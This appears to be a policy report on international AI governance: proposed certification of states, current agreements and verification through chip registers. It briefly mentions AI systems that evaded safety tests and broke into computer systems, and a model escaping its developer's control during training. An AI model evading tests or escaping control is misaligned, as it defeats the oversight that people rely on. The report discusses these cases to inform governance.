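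The penalties may be harder to copy. A country can stop an aircraft when it lands or a ship when it docks, but an AI service arrives over the internet, and a car designed with AI looks like any other car. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies on ICAO, FATF and similar bodies, advises focusing less on which institution fits AI best and more on which functions AI needs. The IAIO combines ICAO's audits with FATF's tests of effectiveness and adds its own trade controls.

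### A common standard and three kinds of licence

The first step is a minimum standard for frontier AI. Trager and colleagues would limit it to threats to public safety, where they think governments' interests overlap most. Countries could still disagree about other issues, such as privacy. The IAIO would write the standard with national regulators and AI companies, and each country would put it into its own law.

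The standard could require countries to license models, the firms that train them and the data centres where they run. The numbers below are examples from the proposal, which gives no figure for firms.

| What needs a licence | Example threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | More than 10²⁴ calculations in training | The developer describes the data, method and hardware in advance, and the firm or outside experts assess the risks |
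| An AI firm | Training above a set amount of compute | The firm shows that its systems are secure and that it has obeyed earlier rules |
| A data centre | More than 1,000 advanced chips | The operator accounts for its chips, turns away unlicensed customers and reports frontier training |

The licences overlap deliberately, so a developer that hid a project from its regulator would still need a data centre operator willing to break the law. But operators could evade a fixed chip threshold by splitting their chips across sites. Four linked sites with 900 chips each would have 3,600 chips in total, and none would need a licence. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators also consider how close together the chips are and how fast their connections are.

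After a model was trained, the regulator would also control who could use it and how, and require safeguards against the theft of its weights. Legislators would make companies liable for harm, because existing law, including American law, may leave many victims unable to sue.

### What the certificate would cover

IAIO auditors would check whether a country had adopted the rules and could reliably enforce them. They would probably judge results as well as laws, as FATF does. National regulators would normally inspect AI companies, so the government would select much of the evidence that the auditors saw.

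Small countries may not be able to afford a regulator that can test frontier models. They could ask the IAIO to monitor their firms, though their own courts and ministries would still have to impose any penalties. Sharing inspectors should cost less than building an agency in every country, and other governments may trust the IAIO's results more than those of a national regulator.

The main alternative is to certify AI systems directly. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) favours this approach, in which accredited private bodies would test systems and countries would recognise one another's certificates. A company could then avoid repeating the same tests in each market. Product certificates suit a hospital choosing a reliable diagnostic tool, but other countries can learn little from them about a dangerous model that its developer never submits for testing. Certifying the state could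 help establish whether anyone would notice such a model.

Researchers already grade governments on their AI rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, a country reaches the top tier if it has taken regulatory action and has rules on permissions, human oversight and record-keeping. The report also covers whether countries recognise foreign certificates and have joined investigations abroad. But a country does not lose trade for getting a low grade.

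### Import bans, export controls and the free-rider problem

Under the IAIO plan, market access would depend on certification. Members would ban imports of goods and services whose supply chains include any AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export advanced chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. Certification would not guarantee access to chips, because governments could still restrict exports for other reasons. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the "no undercut" policy of existing export-control groups, which stops a buyer refused by one member from going to another.

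Trade penalties also hurt the countries that impose them, so each government would rather let others impose them. The IAIO could solve this problem by making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with an uncertified state would lose its own certificate, and the other members would then have to cut it off too. Enforcement would be the default, and governments that wanted to spare a violator would have to organise a change in the rules.

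Suppose Norvia, an invented mid-sized country, earns $10 billion a year from AI-related trade. It earns $4 billion from one large market, $3.5 billion from other certified countries and $2.5 billion from uncertified ones. The table shows how much it would keep if every country applied the rules fully.

| | Large market is certified | Large market has left |
|---|---|---|
| **Norvia stays certified** | $7.5bn | $3.5bn |
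| **Norvia gives up its certificate** | $2.5bn | $6.5bn |

While the large market is a member, enforcing the rules costs Norvia $2.5 billion and refusing would cost it $7.5 billion. If the large market leaves, Norvia must either stop trading with it or leave too, and Norvia would now be $3 billion better off leaving. Its exit would make membership less valuable to its own trading partners, and some of them may follow. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off such a cascade. The agreement might then revert to a weaker version with optional trade restrictions, or collapse.

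The same arithmetic makes the strict version hard to start. Leaving aside the value of safety, Norvia has a reason to join only if more than half of its AI income comes from certified countries. So the founders would need to include several large markets or allow a period for countries to join before the trade rules took effect.

Automatic enforcement also depends on a political decision, because somebody has to declare that a country has failed. Members could vote against suspending a country if they would lose a lot of trade with it. FATF's plenary has never agreed to blacklist Russia, and an IAIO board could be just as reluctant to suspend the United States or China.

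### Norvia from application to suspension

Trager and colleagues do not specify how suspension would work, so the steps in the rest of Norvia's story are based on practices from aviation and anti-money-laundering reviews.

Norvia has two AI companies and one data centre with 20,000 advanced chips. Parliament passes a licensing law and sets up a regulator with 40 staff, none of whom can test a frontier model, so the government asks the IAIO to monitor the larger company. The government also sends the auditors its laws, its licensing records and an account of every chip in the data centre. The auditors find that the law is adequate but that nobody has inspected the data centre. Norvia inspects it, adopts the trade restrictions and receives its certificate in the second year. Its companies can now buy the latest chips and sell to every member.

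Two years later, the smaller company trains a model above the threshold without a licence. The data centre reports the project, as the law requires. But the company employs thousands of people, and a minister tells the regulator to wait until after an election. The IAIO's auditors compare the data centre's reports with the list of licences and find that one model has no licence.

The IAIO gives Norvia 90 days to have the model tested. The government misses the deadline, and the board suspends Norvia's certificate. Other members, acting under their own laws, stop accepting new AI services from Norvia and halt chip shipments to it. Existing contracts continue for now, much as Costa Rica's airlines kept their old routes. The larger company has obeyed every rule but loses its new foreign orders. It lobbies the government, which orders the tests and fines the smaller company. The auditors return,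 and the board restores the certificate eight months after suspending it.

Collective punishment is unfair to the larger company, but the system works because it gives companies that follow the rules a reason to demand that their government enforce them on everyone. Norvia's case goes well partly because the data centre reported honestly and the country needed foreign markets, though people still used an untested model for months. A government that built its own chips and sold mainly to its own citizens would feel much less pressure.

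### Who would run the organisation?

The IAIO could be a UN agency like ICAO, but Trager and colleagues doubt that the great powers agree enough on AI for this to work. The nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, which made it easier to govern the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some of the same governments are competing for the lead in AI. The IAIO could instead be an independent non-profit like the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which has kept the internet's domain name system working but often faces complaints about its legitimacy. A third option is a partnership of governments, companies and charities, like the vaccine alliance Gavi.

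The board would include countries with leading AI industries, countries without them, technical experts and civil society. Leading countries could hold reserved seats that passed to others as the technology spread. The board could also weight votes by the size of each country's economy. But if one country held a third of the voting weight and decisions needed two-thirds in favour, that country could block almost any suspension, including its own. Excluding a country from votes on its own certificate would be a simple safeguard, though its allies could still protect it.

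Secrecy makes the board's work harder because even the standards could reveal valuable information. To choose a sensible training threshold, for example, officials need to know how efficiently the best developers now use their chips. After the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency began to accept intelligence from national governments. It limited access to a few staff, who signed non-disclosure agreements, and some governments briefed only its director and a few others. The IAIO could protect information in the same way. Alternatively, a government could recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, but other countries would have to take the recommendation on trust, and a rival might refuse.

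### Would trade law allow it?

Lawyers still debate how far World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements apply to AI. Trager and colleagues assume they apply and conclude the proposed restrictions would probably be legal. Governments may restrict trade to protect life and health or their essential security interests, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety to disguise protectionism. WTO law also favours rules based on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

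A restriction might still have to pass a "necessity test". WTO judges would weigh how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it and how severely the measure restricts trade. They would also ask whether a milder measure was reasonably available. A ban on an untested frontier model from an uncertified country has an obvious connection to safety. A ban on furniture whose manufacturer had used an uncertified chatbot to write its catalogue would be much harder to defend. The proposed supply-chain rule could cover both, so governments would have to narrow it to AI that posed a real danger.

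### Leaving out military AI

The IAIO would cover only civilian AI. Systems that a state builds under its direct authority for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive purposes would be exempt. Trager and colleagues chose this scope because private companies were building most of the leading models, arms control is slow and often fails, and regulators could gain experience in the civilian field first. They also argue that military projects depend on civilian chips and software, so civilian rules might make those projects somewhat safer.

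The exemption may make the agreement possible, but it leaves a large gap. A government could move a dangerous project from a company to its defence ministry, and the IAIO would lose the right to ask about it. Even an honest government might struggle to separate civilian projects from military ones, since the same model can find security flaws for a bank or an army. At a minimum, members could agree that a model loses its exemption when anyone offers it for civilian use. That would still not address an accident inside a military laboratory or a race between armies.

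### Two lighter proposals

Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, proposes a less formal route. In 2023, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Shankar thinks the process could expand beyond the G7 as FATF did, with regional bodies adapting its standards to local conditions. It already has supporters outside the G7, and sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) belong to its wider group of "Friends".

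In this version, national AI safety institutes, which study and test advanced models, would play the role of financial intelligence units. Those units use similar methods and work with their counterparts abroad. They also rely on banks' legal duty to report suspicious transactions. Without a similar right to information from developers, a safety institute could test only what developers volunteered.

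Shankar also sees limits to the analogy. Critics say FATF imposes too many requirements and reacts slowly to new crimes. AI safety has no ready equivalent of FATF's grey list. The G7 could limit access to advanced models or cloud computing in risky countries, but its members would first have to align their own policies on AI and data protection.

In *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, instead proposes a forum under the G20 that would agree on non-binding rules and have peers review each country's regulators. SCSP expects investors to avoid countries with poor reviews, much as they avoid countries on FATF's lists. It rejects a formal treaty because it doubts that one could be ratified, especially in the United States. It wants China in the forum, partly to discourage it from organising a rival group.

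AI companies above a compute threshold would vote alongside governments, which would have twice as many votes in total. Each government would have at least one vote, and its share would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosted. Suppose 20 countries join and 30 companies qualify, 15 of them American and eight Chinese, and every company has the same number of votes.

| Home country | Government's votes | Its companies' votes | Total |
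|---|---|---|---|
| United States (15 companies) | 23.8% | 16.7% | 40.5% |
| China (8 companies) | 12.7% | 8.9% | 21.6% |
| Six countries with 7 companies between them | 11.1% | 7.8% | 18.9% |
| Twelve countries with no qualifying companies | 19.0% | 0% | 19.0% |

This formula gives the countries that matter most for frontier AI a strong reason to take part. But it has a serious flaw, because a government gains votes whenever another qualifying company moves to its territory. The forum would therefore reward countries that attract companies with lax rules, which is the undercutting it was meant to prevent. The companies would also vote on the rules that bind them, although SCSP hopes the governments' two-thirds share will protect the public interest.

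Both plans would be easier to start than the IAIO, because neither requires governments to cut off trade. For the same reason, both depend on outsiders to punish a country that breaks the agreement. Investors have done this for FATF, but they have less reason to do it for AI safety.

### Which treaties achieve their aims?

Trager and colleagues support their proposed trade restrictions by citing a large 2022 review of treaty research by Hoffman and colleagues. Poirier and Hoffman summarise its results in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The review combined estimates from 224 quantitative evaluations. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, security and maritime issues had no measurable effect overall. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with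 more child labour.

Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design choice that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Oversight, transparency and complaint procedures were not associated with better results. Treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the OECD did better than those from UN agencies, and there were signs that larger forums produced weaker effects.

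These findings favour a small founding group and real penalties over peer review alone. But they support the IAIO less directly than Trager and colleagues imply in writing that treaties with "a trade component" are much more likely to work. The review sorted treaties by subject, and the successful ones were about trade or finance. An AI safety agreement that used import bans would still be about safety. The case for the IAIO therefore rests on the review's finding about enforcement, and governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to obey.

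The maritime result is also a reason not to treat shipping, one of the plan's models, as a proven success. The review covered maritime treaties in general, so it does not show that IMO audits fail.

Hoffman's article *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders, adds that treaties' effects were much smaller when researchers measured them from ratification, and disappeared when measured from entry into force. Hoffman takes this as evidence that treaties work mainly by changing what governments consider normal. If so, negotiations over an AI standard could influence governments before anyone issued a certificate.

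### What has changed since 2023

Some of the proposal's assumptions are out of date. Its example limit of 10²⁴ training calculations is far too low to single out today's frontier models. Forethought's 2026 draft treaty sets its limit a thousand times higher. Trager and colleagues expected to adjust the number, but raising it would also exempt smaller models that become more dangerous as training methods improve. Developers have since learned to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it is used, so the amount of training is a less complete guide to what a model can do.

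The geography of the industry has changed too. By the proposal's count, 16 significant machine-learning systems came from the United States in 2022, eight from the United Kingdom and three from China. China is now the main competitor to the United States, and its companies publish the weights of very capable models. An import ban would do little to keep those models out.

Trager and colleagues also assumed that leading countries would soon adopt licensing or something similar, which the IAIO could then harmonise. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to obtain a licence before training. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

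The timetable was the most optimistic part of the plan. It called for a global summit to start the process and for governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months. Its precedent was the 1944 conference that led to ICAO, where 52 governments negotiated a convention in about a month. The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but governments did not use it to begin work on a certifying body.

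## Which of these models do today's AI agreements resemble?

No international body certifies countries for AI safety, and none can penalise a state for regulating AI badly. Governments have instead built a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with none in charge of the others. *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), from the American think tank Brookings, argues that such networks are more agile than a single organisation and harder for one interest to capture. But each institution can leave the hardest jobs to the others, and so far none has taken on the reviews and penalties that give the anti-money-laundering system its force.

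### Principles for governments and questionnaires for companies

The OECD AI Principles of 2019 were the first agreement between governments on AI. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), all 38 OECD members and eight other countries have signed up to them. These governments made a political commitment to do their best to promote AI that is safe and transparent and respects human rights. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

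Like the OECD's corporate governance standards, the Principles have spread because other lawmakers borrow from them. The G20 based its own AI principles on them, and the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words. But the Principles are too general to serve as a safety standard. A government can agree that AI should be "robust, secure and safe" without deciding which tests a frontier model must pass. The OECD collects national AI policies and studies how governments apply the Principles, but it does not grade each country against them, and a government that ignores them faces no penalty.

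The Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 published in October 2023, is more specific. It lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before and after release, protecting their weights and sharing information about incidents. In February 2025, the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies fill in a standard questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

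The questionnaire works like a weak form of comply or explain. Readers can compare companies' answers to the same questions, but no law or stock exchange requires companies to take part. The OECD does not check the answers, so a developer with poor security could describe it as excellent.

The framework also does not cover governments. Brookings counted 53 countries that had joined the Friends of the Hiroshima Process by September 2024, but joining did not commit them to a review of their own laws.

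### A binding treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries outside Europe can join. States that join must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

By October 2026, the European Union and 20 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, had signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. More than two years after the signing ceremony, the treaty does not yet bind any of them. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. The EU is not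 a member, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states.

Even in force, the convention would be softer than its binding status suggests. It is weak on two of Abbott and Snidal's criteria, precision and delegation. Its follow-up chapter sets up a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of member states, to which each state must report. States would describe their own performance, without foreign assessors or grades. If one state accused another of a breach, the two would have to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means.

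Each state can also decide how to cover private companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's main obligations to these companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The United States has not announced its choice. The EU plans to meet its obligations mainly through the AI Act, which is already law, so ratification will change little for companies there.

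The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet available for use. A frontier model that escaped its developer's control during training could therefore fall outside the treaty.

### Agreeing how to test a model

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects governments' AI safety institutes. The AI Security Institute (2026), Britain's member, lists the participants as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. These participants founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, announced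 the new name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom also became the network's coordinator.

Members have concentrated on the science of testing, and small differences in method can matter a great deal. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task in one attempt. An institute that gives it one attempt will probably see it fail. An institute that allows ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success:

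1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The two institutes could then report opposite findings about the same model.

The network has made some progress on common methods. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, members reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing in San Diego. NIST adds that the consensus reflects much of the American institute's own work, and that the institute will keep advocating for US interests in the network. Such national influence is normal in standard-setting, but it gives countries outside the network a reason to be wary of its methods.

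The network, which does not include China, tests models and compares methods, but it does not examine how well each member regulates its companies. A government that withheld a worrying result would not break any agreed rule.

### The United Nations' panel and Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. They may inform policy but not prescribe it, and they cover only civilian uses. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

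The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting, open to every UN member, where governments can discuss the panel's findings and compare their policies. The General Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue does not set binding rules.

In 2018, Canada and France proposed an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It became the Global Partnership on AI, which launched in 2020 with 15 members and grew to 29. According to Brookings, it struggled because its funding was unstable and because centres in Montreal and Paris controlled most of the work, which left other members feeling little ownership. Many of its experts also expected to recommend policies, while governments insisted that this was their own job. In 2024, it merged with the OECD's AI work.

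The UN has avoided the last of these problems by keeping its scientific panel separate from the governments' debate. The panel could give rival states a common account of the dangers, which would help them judge whether they face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. But its members have no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's test results, so it can't tell one government whether another is keeping its promises.

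### A new organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. China had proposed it a year earlier and will host its headquarters in Shanghai. The other founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. His attendance lent the organisation some prestige, but it is not a UN body.

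Its stated purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance in AI. That could include safety standards, but it could equally mean training courses and shared infrastructure. Neither AsiaOne nor Stan mentions any plan to review members' laws or penalise members that break their commitments.

The organisation matters mainly because of its members. China's government can require Chinese developers to follow a standard, and a permanent organisation could spread that standard to countries that use Chinese models. For now, it resembles the International Maritime Organization in form, but no equivalent of that agency's audits has been announced.

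### The Call for Control

The most ambitious request came from smaller powers. In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They were joined by the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 18 other countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems had evaded safety tests and broken into real computer systems.

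They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's capabilities crossed an agreed threshold.

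Such an institution could perform several of the functions that Trager and colleagues proposed for their International AI Organization. But the signatories agreed only to explore it, and they suggested no penalty for states that fail to comply. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or little more than publishing methods for others to use. A meeting triggered by a capability threshold would also depend on somebody reporting that a model had crossed it, which the Call does not require anyone to do.

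The governments with the most influence over frontier AI did not sign the Call at first. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories on 22 September. The Call remains open for other leaders to endorse.

### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, three of those six governments joined a different agreement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November, according to its text (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign,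 and neither did any Chinese developer.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), another official copy, lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, in a list marked as still being updated. The Dutch copy includes verification, which some governments treat as central to AI safety, among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy leaves it out. One of them may be an earlier draft.

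The signatories made three sets of promises:

- They will create a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It will cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and build a public repository for them.
- They will hold companies responsible for safety. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise the need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
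- They will work on information sharing and early warnings. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories will explore whether they need a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents.

The promise about shutting models down is useful because it applies before release. Several of the other promises are heavily qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. Companies also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This promise adds little in a country whose authorities have set or recognised none, so it does not stop governments from undercutting one another with weaker standards.

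Suppose thieves copy the weights of a signatory company's newest model. The signatories have recognised the value of sharing timely information about such incidents, but the declaration sets no deadline and does not say whom the company must tell. If the company stays silent, other governments have no agreed way to find out about the theft, and no remedy under the declaration if they do. The company's home state may have stricter reporting laws. The United States, home to Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, did not sign the declaration.

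The same gap exists for governments. If one of the nine never set up a whistleblower channel, it would miss no deadline and no reviewer would examine its record.

An earlier Paris statement shows the trade-off between broad membership and demanding promises. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China, signed a call for open, inclusive and ethical AI at the February 2025 summit, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The 2026 declaration is much more specific about frontier models, but far fewer governments have signed it.

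### Who is left out?

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, compared membership of seven important AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, or about 61% of UN members, took part in none. Most of the 118 were developing countries.

Membership of the newer arrangements is still uneven. The table excludes the European Union and its Commission from the country totals.

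| Arrangement | Countries | United States | China | African countries | Latin American and Caribbean countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation network | 9 | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Council of Europe convention (signatories) | 20 | Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 | No | Yes | 10 | At least 3 |
| Call for Control (at launch) | 20 | No | No | 2 | 0 |
| Paris Declaration (Dutch list) | 9 | No | No | 1 | 0 |

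None of the five includes both the United States and China. The two governments are developing a formal AI dialogue with an emergency channel for incidents, and the United States leads a separate accord on AI supply chains. African governments have a much larger role in the Shanghai organisation than in the other four. This is a disadvantage for Western governments that want their safety standards to apply widely, because a country is more likely to adopt rules it helped to write.

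Excluding countries also weakens the rules, because a country that never joined the discussions may not know what to watch for, or whom to warn if a stolen model turns up there.

Governments usually answer the complaint by offering help. The Call's signatories want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The Paris signatories want their testing methods to be accessible in different regions. Such help would be valuable for weakest-link risks. For example, a regulator with good testing tools could check a model in local languages instead of relying on the developer's tests in English.

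But neither text includes a funding pledge, and training does not give a country a vote. The public repository would contain only findings that are not sensitive, so a regulator without other access might never see the most important results on biological weapons or cyberattacks. A poorer country could end up with better tools for checking compliance with rules that other governments wrote. Seats on the bodies that choose the standards would address the complaint more directly. The UN offers every member a seat in its Dialogue, which sets no standards.

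Cost does not fully explain the lack of a more inclusive body. Brookings estimated that a new international initiative needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. A body that inspected countries would cost more, but probably very little compared with what leading AI companies spend.

Richer countries need to build capacity too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

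### The missing parts

Most of today's arrangements resemble one of the older models, but each lacks something that gives that model its effect.

| AI arrangement | Closest older model or proposal | What the AI arrangement lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | OECD corporate governance principles | Graded assessments of countries |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Comply-or-explain codes | A duty to report |
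| Evaluation network | Common reporting rules for bank data | A duty to exchange results |
| Council of Europe convention | Aviation and shipping treaties | Outside audits and limits on market access |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | International Maritime Organization | Any announced audits |
| Call for Control | Proposed International AI Organization | Certificates and trade restrictions |
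| Paris Declaration | Corporate governance standards, with some information exchange | Peer review and a backstop |

The UN panel and Dialogue do not fit any of these models well. They are closer to the climate panel and the conferences that discuss its findings.

None of the arrangements includes country evaluations like FATF's. The nearest equivalent in AI is the World Internet Conference's assessment, which shows that experts from several countries, including China and the United Kingdom, can agree on what to measure. But because it relies on public information, it can more easily show whether a country has a reporting rule than whether companies obey it. Its contributors are mostly companies and researchers rather than governments reviewing their peers, and they say the results should not be read as a judgment or ranking of any country.

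Governments could add peer review without a new treaty. The OECD already runs peer reviews and the Hiroshima reporting framework. The Paris signatories could ask it to check whether each had set up whistleblower channels, required independent testing and dealt with reported incidents. Two of the signatories, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, are not OECD members, but the OECD-based Global Forum on tax already reviews many countries outside the OECD. Governments would first have to turn the declaration's promises into requirements precise enough to grade.

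A penalty would be harder to add. The EU comes closest to having one, because the AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe and allows fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. This works somewhat like the backstop in the minimum tax. But other states have not agreed to the EU's rules as a common minimum, and the fines fall on companies, so a government that regulates its developers badly loses nothing directly.

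The Paris signatories could make access to their exports and markets depend on how well another country regulates AI, but none has promised to do so. Japan and the Netherlands make equipment that chip factories need, and several of the nine governments have large markets.

Two presidencies offer an early chance to go further. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs the Nordic and Baltic countries' digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). These few governments already trust one another and could try out peer review. The United Kingdom's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could close the largest gap in membership, though probably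 with weaker promises than the Nordic and Baltic countries could make.

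## Could anyone tell whether a state was cheating?

Verification means checking that a state or firm is doing what it promised. Nordic and Baltic officials who tried out peer review could read one another's AI laws and question one another's regulators. They would find it much harder to confirm that nobody in a neighbouring country was secretly training a dangerous model. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, an ideal scheme would show one party that another was following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe.

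### Who holds the records?

Reviewers of banks and tax offices rely on records kept for other reasons, such as account statements and court files. Similar records exist for AI. Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, already log which chips a customer uses, for how many hours and with how much power, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists these logs among 20 mechanisms that governments could use to oversee AI through its hardware.

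| What reviewers of banks and tax offices read | Closest AI equivalent | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | AI laws and licensing rules | Governments, usually in public |
| Prosecutions and case files | Licence decisions, inspection reports and fines | The AI regulator |
| Customers' identity documents | Identities of the people and firms renting chips | Cloud companies |
| Account balances and payments | Chip-hours, power use and logs of training runs | Cloud companies, electricity suppliers and developers |
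| Registers of company owners | Records of who bought which chips | Chip makers and resellers |

A developer that owns its data centre has the only detailed account of what its chips did. Most large payments, by contrast, pass through a bank that is legally required to keep records. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United Kingdom and, until 2025, the United States all relied on developers' own figures for the compute they used in training. None had an independent technical way to confirm those figures.

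### What peer review can check

An agreement on frontier AI would require outsiders to check that a state has passed the law, that its regulator enforces it, and that no large unreported training or internal use takes place. Internal use means a company runs a model for its own purposes without releasing it.

Existing peer review can confirm that a state has passed the law, since reviewers only have to read it. It can also judge enforcement reasonably well, as FATF's effectiveness ratings show. Reviewers could choose ten licensed models at random, ask the regulator for the test results and find out what it did about the worst results. They would need access to the regulator's files but not to any model.

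The same method fails for unreported projects, because a regulator has no records of a project it doesn't know about. If the government itself is hiding the project, the regulator may have orders to leave it alone. FATF's reviewers have a similar problem, but a country can miss many money launderers and still have a useful system, whereas a single hidden frontier model could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement.

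*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the technical problem further. Outsiders have to confirm that declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of spotting a false declaration, an 80% chance of spotting undeclared work at a known site and a 20% chance of finding a hidden site. The government will build a hidden site and have only a 20% chance of being caught, however good the audits of known sites are.

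### Following the chips

Very few companies can make the chips that large-scale training needs. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments could therefore give each chip an identity number at the factory and record every later sale, move and disposal. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested exploring a register of chip owners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining a global register with identity checks on buyers.

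A register works best for new chips. Of about 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the data centres housing just 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. A state that joined an agreement would declare the chips it already had, and other states would have to search for any it left out.

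Registers also become inaccurate when owners move chips illegally. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. The article is an interview about a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, that compared five ways to check a chip's location. The study found that only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough.

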